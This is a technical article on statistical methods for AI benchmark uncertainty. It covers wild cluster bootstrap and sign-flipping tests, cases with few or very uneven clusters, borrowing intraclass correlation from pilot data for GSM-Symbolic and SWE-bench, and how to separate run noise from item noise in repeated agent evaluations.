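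*Wild Bootstrap Inference for Linear Regressions with Many Covariates* (Li, 2025) shows how much a version of the wild bootstrap can improve on the normal approximation. Li simulated regressions with 100 observations and tested a true hypothesis at the 5% level. The standard formula that allows for unequal noise rejected the hypothesis 7.1% of the time with 10 control variables, 18.6% with 50 and 58.1% with 90. A wild bootstrap adjusted for the number of controls rejected it between 3.3% and 5.1% of the time in the same simulations. The simulated noise was equal for all observations, so the experiment tests how the method handles many controls more than how it handles uneven noise.

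### One sign per cluster

Cameron and colleagues adapted the method to clustered data in 2008. Their change was to draw one weight for each cluster and apply it to all the cluster's residuals. If a system did unexpectedly well on every task in a repository, it does unexpectedly well or unexpectedly badly on all of them in each artificial dataset, so the correlation within the repository survives. To test whether a coefficient β (a slope, a difference or a mean) equals some value β₀, the steps are:

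1. Fit the model and compute t = (β̂ − β₀)/SE, with β̂ the estimate and SE its clustered standard error.
2. Fit the model again with β fixed at β₀, and keep the fitted values and residuals of this restricted fit.
3. Draw +1 or −1 for each cluster, multiply all its residuals by that number, and add them to the restricted fitted values.
4. Fit the full model to this artificial dataset, and compute t* in the same way as t, with a new clustered standard error.
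5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of datasets in which |t*| is at least as large as |t|.

A 95% interval consists of every β₀ that this test doesn't reject at the 5% level. Its endpoints are the two values at which the p-value crosses 5%, which can be found by running the test over a range of β₀. This is fast because the computation needs only a few totals from each cluster, however many items the cluster contains. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend using at least 9,999 artificial datasets.

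Step 2 fixes β at β₀ because a freely estimated β partly fits the noise, which shrinks the residuals. For a mean, if β₀ is the true value, the residuals from β₀ are the actual errors. Using the observed mean instead gives the shrunken residuals that caused the problem with the large repository.

The method also keeps the cluster sizes as they are, so the 55-task repository, which the cluster bootstrap often left out or duplicated, appears exactly once in every artificial dataset. MacKinnon and colleagues think this is one reason the wild version gives more accurate tests for regressions. But it has fewer uses, because the artificial scores are no longer right-or-wrong results. With β₀ = 0.8, for example, flipping the residual of a pass gives a score of 0.6. Such scores can't be used to compute an F1 score or a ranking that needs real outcomes.

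### The simulations with few clusters

The simulations that made the method popular use a regression in which observations in the same cluster share part of the predictor and part of the noise. Webb (2014), in *Reworking Wild Bootstrap Based Inference for Clustered Errors*, reran this design with 50,000 simulated samples for each number of clusters. Each cluster has 30 observations, and the intraclass correlation is 0.5 for both the predictor and the noise. The design effect for a slope depends on the product of these two correlations, and here it is 1 + 29 × 0.25 = 8.25. A test that ignores clustering should then reject a true null hypothesis about 49.5% of the time instead of 5%, and the rate in Webb's simulations was nearly 50%.

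Tests using clustered standard errors with normal critical values did much better, but still rejected far too often with very few clusters. Switching to the t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom greatly reduced the excess rejections but did not eliminate them, because the spread of predictor values varies by chance between clusters, giving some clusters much more influence on the slope than others.

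Cameron and colleagues found that the wild cluster bootstrap kept its error rate close to 5% with as few as five clusters, whereas resampling whole clusters rejected too often with fewer than 30. This result is the main reason for the method's reputation. At five clusters, however, the error rate depends heavily on how ties are treated, as the case of a plain average shows.

An evaluator can run a similar check on real data. MacKinnon and colleagues describe placebo regressions, which add a meaningless variable to a real dataset and test it for significance. For a coding benchmark, one could label a random half of the repositories as having a tool that doesn't exist, test whether the label predicts scores, and repeat this a thousand times. About 5% of the tests should be significant at the 5% level. If 30% are, the standard error leaves out some of the dependence.

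### Average scores: flipping the signs of cluster sums

For an average score, the wild cluster bootstrap reduces to arithmetic on G numbers. To test whether the true mean is μ₀, we subtract μ₀ from every item score and add up the results in each cluster, which gives sums T₁ to T_G. The observed mean differs from μ₀ by ΣT_c/n, and an artificial mean differs from it by Σv_cT_c/n. The test asks how often random signs produce a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. (With equal clusters, dividing by the clustered standard error doesn't change the p-value, because flipping signs leaves ΣT_c² the same. With unequal clusters it can change it.)

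This is a randomisation test, an older method that doesn't need a large sample. *Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2025) sets out the argument. If the clusters are independent and each cluster's sum is equally likely to be +x or −x when the hypothesis is true, then all 2^G sign patterns are equally likely. The observed pattern is one random draw from them, so the chance that it ranks among the most extreme 5% is at most 5%. This holds for any number of clusters, any cluster sizes and any correlation within clusters.

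Economists use the wild cluster bootstrap routinely, but AI evaluations seem to make little or no use of it so far. It suits a comparison of two systems well. Suppose two coding agents attempt the same 20 tasks from each of eight repositories. The number of tasks that agent A passes minus the number that agent B passes is

+8, +4, +3, +2, +1, +1, 0, −2

In total, A passes 17 more of the 160 tasks, a difference of 10.6 points. If the agents are equally good, μ₀ is zero and the cluster sums are these eight numbers. Flipping the signs of a set of repositories gives a total of at least +17 only if the numbers in the set add up to zero or less. Six such sets leave out the 0: the empty set, {−2}, {−2, 2}, {−2, 1, 1}, and {−2, 1}, which counts twice because there are two 1s. Adding the 0 to each gives six more, for 12 in all. Reversing every sign in these 12 patterns gives another 12, with totals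 of −17 or less, so the p-value is 24/256, or 0.094.

To get an interval, we repeat this for other values of μ₀. For a μ₀ above the observed difference, the count turns out to have a simple form:

p = (1 + K) / 2^(G − 1)

where K is the number of sets of clusters whose combined average is at least μ₀. With eight clusters, 2^(G − 1) is 128, and p exceeds 5% as soon as K reaches 6. So the upper limit of the 95% interval is the sixth-highest average that any set of repositories has. The repository averages run from +40 points to −10. The highest set averages are 40, 30, 27.5, 25, 25 and 23.3 points, so the upper limit is 23.3. The lower limit is the sixth-lowest average, −1.7.

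| Method | 95% interval, in points | p-value for equal agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 0.2 to 21.0 | 0.045 |
| Clustered standard error, t distribution | −1.9 to 23.2 | 0.085 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | −1.7 to 23.3 | 0.094 |

Using the multiplier of 1.96 makes the difference look significant when the data don't support that conclusion. The other two methods give nearly the same result, even though one assumes that cluster totals are normally distributed and the other assumes only that their distribution is symmetric. MacKinnon and colleagues treat such agreement as a sign that the small number of clusters isn't causing serious problems.

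Symmetry is a natural assumption when comparing two agents. If they are interchangeable, swapping their names turns every difference d into −d without changing the probabilities. For the score of a single system, the assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a red-team evaluation uses prompts from ten templates, and a model has an independent 10% chance of being vulnerable to each template. If it is vulnerable to a template, it fails on all of that template's prompts. The true failure rate is 10%, but in 35% of evaluations the model is vulnerable to none of the ten templates and the observed rate is zero. Every cluster sum is then negative for any μ₀ above zero, the p-value is 1/512, and the test rejects all such values, including the true one. The interval runs from 0% to 0%, as the Wald interval would, so its coverage can't exceed 65%.

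### Five clusters can't give a 95% interval

With five clusters there are 2⁵ = 32 sign patterns. The observed pattern and the one with every sign flipped both give a statistic as large as the observed one. A valid test must count these ties, so its smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The test can therefore never reject at the 5% level, however large the difference or however many items each cluster contains, and the 95% interval is unbounded. For a pass rate, it runs from 0% to 100%.

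| Clusters | Smallest p-value | Real error rate of a 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 4.9% |

With six equal clusters, the interval runs from the lowest cluster average to the highest. It misses the true value only if all six averages fall on the same side of it, which happens 2 times in 64 if the averages are distributed symmetrically around the true value. Under the same assumption, the range for five clusters misses 2 times in 32, so an evaluator with five repositories can report the range of the repository averages as a 93.75% interval.

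Cameron and colleagues nevertheless reported good results with five clusters. They drew the sign patterns at random, so their several hundred artificial datasets repeated the same few patterns. The observed t statistic then ties with many artificial ones, which leaves a range of possible p-values. In Webb's illustration, it ties with 31 of 999, and the p-value could be anything from 0.14 to 0.20. Cameron and colleagues took the midpoint. For the most extreme pattern, the range is 0 to 0.0625 and the midpoint is about 0.031, which counts as significant. Under symmetry, this pattern occurs 6.25% of the time when the hypothesis is true. The error rate is therefore close to the stated 5% but above it, and is determined by the number of patterns. Webb calls such rates "deceivingly reliable" and recommends listing all the patterns when there are few, which also removes the randomness of the draws.

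### Webb's six-point weights

Webb's way around the shortage of patterns is to let the weights vary in size as well as sign. Each cluster's weight is one of six values, with equal probability:

−√(3/2), −1, −√(1/2), √(1/2), 1, √(3/2)

Webb's six-point weights have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, like weights of ±1. Their fourth moment is 7/6 instead of 1, so extreme values are only slightly more common. Five clusters have 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns of these weights, which makes p-values below 5% possible. In Webb's simulations they generally did better than normally distributed weights, which offer unlimited patterns but have a fourth moment of 3. MacKinnon and colleagues judge them almost as good as ±1 for most numbers of clusters, and sometimes much better when there are very few.

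The finer p-values from six-point weights depend on more than symmetry. Suppose five repositories all favour agent A by almost exactly 10 points. With weights of ±1 the p-value is 0.0625, the probability that five coin flips all land the same way. With six-point weights it is 6/7,776, or 0.0008, because almost any change in the relative sizes of the five sums makes them less consistent and lowers t*. The close agreement between the repositories therefore counts as evidence, much as it does in a t test. That is reasonable if cluster totals are roughly normal, but the exact guarantee for sign flips doesn't cover it. With five clusters, it is safer to report the t interval alongside any result from these weights.

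### When the clusters are few but large

Symmetry settles the matter for an average. Regressions need more, because the restricted fit still has to estimate the other coefficients. Canay, Santos and Shaikh, in *The Wild Bootstrap with a "Small" Number of "Large" Clusters*, worked out conditions under which the method is valid with a fixed number of clusters, as long as each contains many observations. The main ones are:

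- No cluster is negligible in size compared with the others.
- Dependence within each cluster is weak enough for its total to be approximately normal.
- The predictors have similar distributions in all clusters. More exactly, after removing what the other predictors explain, the variation left in the predictor of interest must have the same structure in each cluster, up to a scale factor, and its relation to the other predictors must be the same too.

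Under these conditions, a version of the test that compares the estimates without dividing by a standard error has an error rate between α − 1/2^(G − 1) and α, where α is the nominal level and G is the number of clusters. The usual version, which uses t statistics, can have an error rate above α, but by no more than about 0.008 with eight or more clusters. Both results require the restricted fit, and the first fails with Mammen's or Webb's weights.

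The second condition fails if an entire repository is easy or hard for a system, because the shared effect never averages out and the repository's total doesn't become normal as it gains tasks. Canay and colleagues point out that a separate intercept for each cluster can absorb such an effect. This works if each repository contains tasks with the tool and tasks without it, so that the comparison takes place inside repositories. If whole repositories get the tool or don't, the intercepts absorb the tool's effect too. Canay and colleagues say that their conditions are hard to satisfy in such designs.

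The wild cluster bootstrap fails most visibly when only one or two clusters receive the treatment. It almost never rejects, while most other tests reject far too often. The restricted fit assumes that the tool has no effect, so a large real effect ends up in the residuals of the one repository that has the tool. Flipping the sign of those residuals produces artificial effects of about the same size in both directions, so the observed effect doesn't stand out. MacKinnon and colleagues advise plotting the artificial t statistics, which often form two separate humps here.

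If the evaluator assigned the tool to repositories at random, an alternative is to recompute the difference under every possible assignment. The p-value is the share of assignments that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With the tool in one repository out of ten, there are only ten assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. With three out of ten, there are 120 assignments and the smallest is about 0.008. No analysis can make up for having only one treated repository, but assigning the tool task by task within repositories would avoid the problem.

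### When a few clusters are enormous

With many clusters, a test usually works even if its assumptions don't hold exactly, because the sum of many independent cluster totals is close to normal even if each total is skewed. Chiang and colleagues show that this can fail when cluster sizes are very uneven. City and firm sizes, for example, often follow a power law, under which the chance that a cluster exceeds size x falls off roughly as 1/x^a. If a is below 2, the variance of cluster size is infinite. If items in a cluster are also correlated, the largest cluster never becomes a negligible part of the total, however many clusters there are, and the t statistic doesn't approach a normal distribution. In their illustration, a test with the usual cutoff of 1.96 has a true error rate of 5.3% at a = 1.75, 8.7% at a = 1.5 and 25% at a = 1.25.

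They prove that the cluster bootstrap and the wild cluster bootstrap are both inconsistent in this situation, meaning that the distributions these methods simulate don't converge to the true one as the number of clusters grows. Sign flipping is still exact for symmetric cluster sums, whatever the cluster sizes. But if the sums are skewed, as they usually are for a system that passes 95% of its tasks, a larger sample no longer removes the error that the skew causes.

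Such data may be common. Chiang and colleagues tested whether the normal approximation holds for 31 recent articles with clustered standard errors in two leading economics journals, and rejected that hypothesis for 24 of them. Benchmarks that take every usable task from public repositories or websites could easily have similarly uneven clusters, though nobody seems to have run this test on them.

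One proposed remedy, subsampling, computes the t statistic on many small sets of clusters, each drawn without replacement, and uses the results to set critical values in place of ±1.96. It keeps the original estimate but needs enough clusters for the small sets to be informative. The other proposed remedy divides each cluster's contribution by its size so that no cluster can dominate. For an average score, this changes the target from the average over items to the average over clusters. Capping the number of tasks per repository has a similar effect. If a system does better on large repositories than on small ones, the capped score is a biased estimate of the original score.

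## Benchmarks drawn from a handful of sources

The clustered standard error and cluster bootstraps use an evaluation's own results to estimate how much its sources differ. With only one or two sources, those results contain almost no information about the differences, so a better formula can't help much. Qiu kept the number of items fixed and measured how badly intervals fail as the items come from fewer sources. Qiu also tested a remedy that gets the missing information from other evaluations.

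### The same number of items from fewer sources

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025) turned 100 school maths questions into templates. In one, the solver must work out how many of a child's toys are bouncy balls, given the total and the number of blocks, stuffed animals and rings. Changing the names and numbers in a template produces variants with the same solution steps. Harder versions of the questions bring the total to 250 templates.

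Qiu had a small maths model attempt 20 variants of every template, 64 times each, and treated the average over this pool as the true score. Qiu then drew 1,000 evaluations of each of four kinds from the pool. Every evaluation had 100 problems, 16 attempts per problem and the same mix of difficulty levels.

| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of the naive interval | Coverage of the template bootstrap |
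|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The naive interval is about 13.5 points wide in every row because 100 problem scores have about the same spread whether they come from 100 templates or ten. Its coverage starts above 95% because the naive formula doesn't account for 100 templates being a large share of the pool.

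About three quarters of the variance in problem scores lies between templates, so a second variant of the same template adds little information. This share, ρ, is high partly because each problem score is an average over 16 attempts, which removes most of the run noise. ρ would be lower with one attempt per problem.

The template bootstrap does much better than the naive interval, but with ten templates its coverage is below even the roughly 90% that ten clusters usually give. The ten templates are split 4, 3 and 3 across the difficulty levels. If the bootstrap resamples within levels, the small-sample calculation gives about 85%, which matches the measured coverage.

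The number of templates also matters for claims based on the full dataset. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that most of 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the original questions, and took this as evidence that the models don't really reason. But the 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 of the models, resampled whole templates, and found a significant change in only 8. For 4 of those, the change was no longer significant after the analysis accounted for the larger numbers in the variant questions.

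Qiu's other experiment uses SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks from 12 repositories. Django supplies nearly half of the tasks, and the five largest repositories together supply over 80% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Qiu collected the public results of 129 coding systems and drew evaluations of 40 tasks, either at random from all 500 or from a few repositories. Qiu had to leave out any repository with fewer tasks than the design needed.

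| Repositories × tasks from each | Repositories large enough | Coverage of the repository bootstrap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 10 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 9 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 7 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 3 | 0% |

Repositories differ far less than templates do. For the median system, differences between repositories account for 3.4% of the variance. The standard deviation of the score is 7.1 points for 40 random tasks and rises only to 9.0 when the tasks come from two repositories. Even when all 40 tasks come from one repository, the naive interval still covers the full score 83% of the time. With so few sources, the repository bootstrap is much worse than the naive interval, which ignores the clusters.

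### Why one source isn't enough

With two repositories, A and B, a quarter of the artificial datasets contain A twice, a quarter contain B twice, and the rest contain one of each. The percentile interval therefore runs from the lower repository average to the higher one. It contains the true score only if one average is above that score and the other is below. If each average is equally likely to fall on either side, the interval contains the true score half the time, close to the measured 53%. With one repository, every artificial dataset is the same, so the interval has zero width.

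Suppose a system passes 28 of 40 Django tasks. Its pass rate may be 70% in every repository, or 70% in Django and anywhere from 30% to 100% elsewhere. The 40 results are equally likely in both cases, so no calculation on them can show which is true.

Two repositories give a little information, but a valid interval based on it is too wide to be useful. If a system passes 60% of tasks in one and 80% in the other, the standard error of the mean is 10 points. For a 95% interval, the t distribution with one degree of freedom has a multiplier of 12.7, so the interval is 70% plus or minus 127 points.

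Survey statisticians have long had the same problem with strata, the subgroups from which they sample separately. If a stratum contains only one sampled unit, such as one town, its variance can't be estimated. In *Stratum with only one PSU detected*, a help page for Stata users, McDowell suggests either deleting the stratum or treating its data as part of another one. Deleting the only source in a benchmark would leave no data, so the evaluator has to use data from outside the benchmark.

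### Borrowing the correlation

Earlier results on the same benchmark, or a pilot study, can supply the missing ρ. For sources with m items each, the steps are:

1. Collect item scores from many sources, using data other than the evaluation itself.
2. Compute the variance of the source averages and subtract the average within-source variance divided by m. This leaves B, the variance between sources.
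3. Divide B by the sum of B and the within-source variance to get ρ.
4. Multiply the naive standard error of the new evaluation by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), the square root of the design effect, where V is the number of items it takes from each source.

For GSM-Symbolic, Qiu's pilot gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten problems per template, the multiplier is √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, which raises the naive standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured standard deviation of 9.2. On SWE-bench, the pilot ρ was 0.037, so the multiplier for 40 tasks from one repository is 1.56. This widens the interval for 28 passes out of 40 from 56%–84% to 48%–92%.

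A fair test of this remedy must keep the pilot separate from the data used to check it. Qiu split GSM-Symbolic by original question, with the 40 templates made from 15 questions as the pilot and the templates from the other 85 questions as held-out data, and repeated this for 20 random splits. An earlier version split the templates separately within each difficulty level, so most of the pilot questions also appeared in the held-out data in an easier or harder form. For SWE-bench, ten randomly chosen systems formed the pilot and the other 119 were held out. Both groups attempted the same 500 tasks, as happens when a team uses old results to plan the test of a new system.

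For evaluations drawn from few sources, the widened intervals covered the true score 93% to 98% of the time on GSM-Symbolic and 94% to 95% on SWE-bench, even with a single repository.

Pilots are often too small to measure ρ well. *How big should the pilot study for my cluster randomised trial be?* (2016) reached that conclusion from simulations of medical trials that assign whole groups, such as one clinic's patients, to a treatment. Qiu's pilots still gave usable intervals, with 90% coverage on GSM-Symbolic from six questions and 94% on SWE-bench from three earlier systems.

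Testing more systems can't make up for having few repositories, though. All 129 of Qiu's systems ran on the same 12, so their ρ measures how much those repositories differ. That suits Qiu's target, the score on all 500 tasks. For a claim about software in general, ρ itself is uncertain because it is estimated from 12 hand-picked repositories.

### Two coding benchmarks in use

SWE-bench Verified Mini is a cheaper, 50-task version of the benchmark. Its task list in *SWE-Replay* (2026) contains 25 tasks from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and none from the other ten repositories. Mini's page on a Princeton leaderboard for AI agents describes it as a random subset, but a random draw would include about four tasks from Sphinx and more than 20 from those ten repositories.

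The leaderboard's top agent solved 72% of the tasks in its only run and has no error bar. With 25 tasks per repository and Qiu's ρ of 0.037, the widened interval is about 55% to 89%. This is rough because whoever picked the subset tried to match the full benchmark's difficulty. Paired comparisons between agents are more precise. For agents with several runs, the leaderboard shows the lowest and highest score. These bars reflect only variation between runs, so one agent that scored 24% twice has a bar of zero width. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

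The full benchmark has a milder form of the problem. The system in *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) solved 374 of the 500 tasks, or 74.8%. The paper gives a Wilson interval of 70.8% to 78.4% and a repository bootstrap interval of 67.0% to 79.8%. It also lists the results for each repository, which are enough to calculate two more standard errors.

- The clustered formula, with its G/(G − 1) factor, gives 1.9 points, the same as the naive formula.
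- The repository results imply a ρ of about 0.03, close to Qiu's median. For clusters of these sizes the design effect is about 5, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an interval of 66% to 83%.

The clustered formula shows no effect of clustering because it misses much of the error from a dominant cluster, and Django accounts for 46% of the tasks. The calculation with ρ avoids this problem by assuming that large and small repositories vary equally, which is hard to confirm with only 12 repositories. The wider interval is still safer for a claim about new repositories with similar shares of the tasks, but the Wilson interval is adequate for a claim about these 12.

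### Planning before the evaluation

An evaluator can also use ρ beforehand to decide how many sources to include. Qiu predicted how much larger the standard deviation would be than with 100 separate templates or 40 random tasks. The table compares the textbook factor √(1 + (V − 1)ρ) with a prediction that adds the finite-population correction for the sources and items available.

| Design | Textbook factor | With finite-population correction | Measured |
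|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic, 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| GSM-Symbolic, 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench, 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench, 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| SWE-bench, 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| SWE-bench, 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

These are medians, and predictions from a single pilot are less accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, the prediction from one split could be 13% too low or 16% too high. The textbook factor is too small on this benchmark because the comparison design uses 100 separate templates, which are much of the held-out pool, so its score varies unusually little. The naive standard error does not adjust for a limited pool, so the textbook factor is still the right one for widening an interval.

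Suppose a team can run at most 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants a standard deviation of at most 4 points. Qiu's pilot predicts a standard deviation of 2.6 points with 100 templates, 3.9 with 50, 6.4 with 20 and 9.1 with 10, so 50 is the smallest of these four options that meets the target. The standard deviations in the held-out data were 2.6, 3.9, 6.5 and 9.1. If the team had only 20 templates, doubling the number of problems from each would reduce the standard deviation by about 2%, and using an unlimited number would reduce it by about 3%.

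The plan with 50 templates meets the target only for the score on the existing pool. If the team wants to know how the model does on new templates, the finite-population correction no longer applies and the standard deviation is about 3.4 × 1.32, or 4.5 points.

A pilot can use more model calls than it saves. Qiu's pilot took 2,560 calls, compared with 1,600 for one evaluation of 100 problems. A pilot is worthwhile if a team reuses its estimate of ρ for many versions of a model. On SWE-bench, earlier results are public, so the pilot needs no new model calls.

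### Systems with a different ρ

A borrowed ρ describes a typical system. For the middle 90% of the SWE-bench systems, ρ ranged from 0.007 to 0.073. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, those values give multipliers of 1.06 and 1.55. A team that uses the typical multiplier of 1.31 will get an interval that is too wide for some systems and too narrow for others, even if coverage across all systems is 95%.

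Qiu suggests that a team plan with the pilot value, then estimate its own system's ρ from the results. That works if the system has run on many repositories, but two are too few for a useful estimate, just as they are too few for a useful interval. Qiu used the same model for the pilot and the evaluation on GSM-Symbolic, so those results don't show whether ρ carries over from one model to another.

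### Success in at least one of 16 attempts

The remedy fails for pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 attempts at a problem succeeds. The widened intervals covered the true pass@16 score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10.

If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At k = 16, a problem with a 50% chance of being solved per attempt is almost certain to be solved, one with a 20% chance has a pass@16 of 97%, and one with a 5% chance has a pass@16 of 56%. Most differences between easy and moderately hard templates therefore disappear, and the variance comes mainly from the few very hard ones. A pilot of 15 questions may include several of these very hard templates or almost none, which probably explains why the estimated ρ for pass@16 ranged from 0 to 0.61 between splits. When the estimate is 0, the widened interval is the same as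 the naive one. Larger pilots help somewhat. With 24 questions, coverage rose to 88% and 82%.

Sixteen attempts also give very little information about a problem's pass@16. The usual estimate of pass@k is the share of all sets of k attempts that contain a success, and 16 attempts form only one set of 16. Each problem therefore scores 0 or 1, and the pilot can't separate run noise from real differences between variants of a template. Qiu recommends labelling such intervals as uncalibrated for any k above 1.

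The earlier data split made the remedy look better here, with coverage of 87% and 80%. Some of that gain may have come from the split having more different questions, about 35 instead of 15, rather than from overlap with the held-out data. For single attempts, the choice of split made almost no difference.

### A good fit without shared sources

The widening formula can work well even when no shared source causes the correlation. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, labelled by subject and difficulty but not by source. Qiu sorted them into 35 combinations of subject and level, treated each combination as a cluster, and drew evaluations consisting of every problem from 12 of the 35 clusters. With the pilot ρ of 0.40, the formula predicted that the standard deviation would grow by a factor of 3.14, and the measured factor was 2.87. Widening the naive interval raised its coverage from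 58% to 95%.

The scores varied because some draws contained more hard problems than others, which can be mistaken for strong evidence of clustering. When Qiu gave every draw the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, the naive interval covered the true score 99% of the time. The formula works for any grouping that explains part of the variance, as long as the evaluation draws whole groups. A real evaluation of MATH-500 wouldn't leave out 23 of the 35 combinations of subject and level at random, so it wouldn't need the correction. To find out whether shared sources matter, the evaluator should fix the mix of subjects and levels before computing ρ.

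Task difficulty also accounts for much of the correlation within SWE-bench repositories. After Qiu adjusted for how many other systems solved each task, the median ρ fell from 0.034 to 0.012.

Drawing repositories with equal probability biases the interval's centre downward by 3 to 4 points, and widening the interval doesn't correct this. In *Kozuchi Agent*, for example, the system's average pass rate over the nine repositories with at least ten tasks, counting each repository equally, is 69.8%, 5 points below its overall score. Nearly all of the gap comes from pylint, where the system solved 3 of 10 tasks. Pylint has 2% of the benchmark's tasks but a ninth of the weight in this average.

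Reweighting the drawn tasks to match the full benchmark's mix of difficulty removed most of this bias in Qiu's data. It also lowered the standard deviation to about 5.5 points in every design, compared with 7.1 points for the unweighted score on 40 random tasks.

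## Repeated runs and nested agent evaluations

Repeated attempts at a single task form a cluster too, and agent evaluations often have several levels of clusters above that. DigiWorld, the benchmark in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, has 15 simulated Android apps with 387 scenarios, which are task templates such as paying someone a certain amount. Each scenario has many configurations, which differ in the details of the task, the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. The agent runs one or more times on each configuration. Each run counts as one result, however many steps it takes (correlation between steps is a separate problem).

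### Item noise and run noise

Suppose an evaluation has n items and K runs of each, and let x be the system's true pass rate on an item. The variance of the score is

Var(s̄) = ( Var(x) + E[x(1 − x)] / K ) / n

The first term is item noise, which arises because a different set of items would have been easier or harder, and the second is run noise. Doubling the runs halves the run noise term but doesn't change the item noise term.

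Miller works through a case where the items' true pass rates, x, are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Var(x) is then 1/12 and the run noise, the average of x(1 − x), is 1/6, so a single result has a variance of 1/4. Extra runs reduce only the run noise, so they can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. Two runs per item remove a third, four remove half, and six remove five-ninths.

If an analyst treats all the runs as independent, the calculated standard error keeps falling towards zero as K, the number of runs per item, grows. In this example, the correlation between two runs of the same item is (1/12)/(1/4), or 1/3, so the design effect is 1 + (K − 1)/3.

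| Runs per item | Correct standard error, relative to one run | Pooled standard error, relative to one run | Coverage of the pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 82% | 71% | 91% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% | 83% |
| 6 | 67% | 41% | 77% |
| 20 | 61% | 22% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of this kind with 20 runs each. The score was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points when they grouped the runs by task and 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 results. Run noise alone accounted for 2.0 points. As they increased the runs per task from 2 to 100, the pooled standard error kept shrinking, but the grouped one stayed high because there were still only 20 tasks.

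Clustering the standard error by item fixes this. Here, that means applying the ordinary formula to the n item averages, which accounts for both kinds of noise without having to separate them. If the items come from a sample of repositories, the clusters are the repositories, each containing all the runs of its items.

An analyst can separate item variance from run variance with the same subtraction that isolates the variance between sources in a pilot study. The item variance is the variance of the n item averages minus the run variance divided by K. The subtraction is needed because every item average still contains some run noise. Wang tested the calculation on comparisons between models on MATH-500, with five answers per question. Without the subtraction, the estimate of item noise was typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

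### Two standard errors from the same runs

Repeated runs let an evaluator make two different claims from one set of results. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 scientific problems with five trials of each, reports the uncertainty for both. For the score on these 65 tasks, it uses only the run variance, and the standard error is

SE = √( Σ vᵢ / K ) / n

where vᵢ is the sample variance of the K results on task i. To show how much the score depends on the choice of tasks, it resamples whole tasks with all their trials. The second kind of interval can be wide. A lead of 5.2 points for one GPT-6.2 variant over another has an interval from 0.0 to 10.5.

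*PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests agents on engineering design, instead resamples the runs within each of its 26 tasks to get an interval for that fixed set of tasks. With three runs per task, the interval for the overall score is 0.305 to 0.326. This is somewhat too narrow even for those 26 tasks, because drawing three runs with replacement from three observed ones reproduces only two-thirds of the run variance, making the standard error 18% too small on average. Correcting it widens the interval to about 0.303 to 0.328. The formula above does not have this problem because the sample variance already divides by K − 1.

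### More runs or more tasks

If an evaluator can afford a fixed number of runs, B, and has plenty of tasks, the variance for M tasks is

Var(x)/M + E[x(1 − x)]/B

The run noise depends only on the total number of runs, so repeating a task has no advantage over trying a new one. Messing found this on MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that could use the same budget for more questions or prompt wordings. If differences between questions made up all the variance, using a third as many questions would multiply the error by √3, or about 1.7.

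Repeated runs become useful when no more tasks are available, or when the claim concerns only the existing tasks. How much they help depends on the agent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs and on two tasks in four of the five, and never got full credit on the other six. Variation between runs therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance of a single result, and making five runs instead of one reduces the standard error of an estimate that generalizes to new tasks by only 3%. *AgentLens* (2026) chose a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, to expose variation between runs. Of 32 test points, the model passed 15 in all five runs, failed one in all five, and had mixed results on the other 16.

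A few repeats can also show that more are unnecessary. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) splits a budget between different tasks and repeated runs, and uses disagreements between repeats to limit the estimated error. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations. The median reduction was 31%.

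Extra runs help most in comparisons between similar systems. If two systems have the same true pass rate on every task, subtracting their scores cancels the item noise, but the variances from run noise add. In Miller's example, the variance of the difference on one task is 1/6 + 1/6, all from run noise, so enough repeats could bring it close to zero. Wang found that run noise usually exceeds item noise in paired comparisons of language models. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, the typical standard error of a difference with one answer per problem was 6 points for an unpaired comparison and 4 points for a paired one. Averaging many answers per problem reduced the paired standard error to 1 to 2 points.

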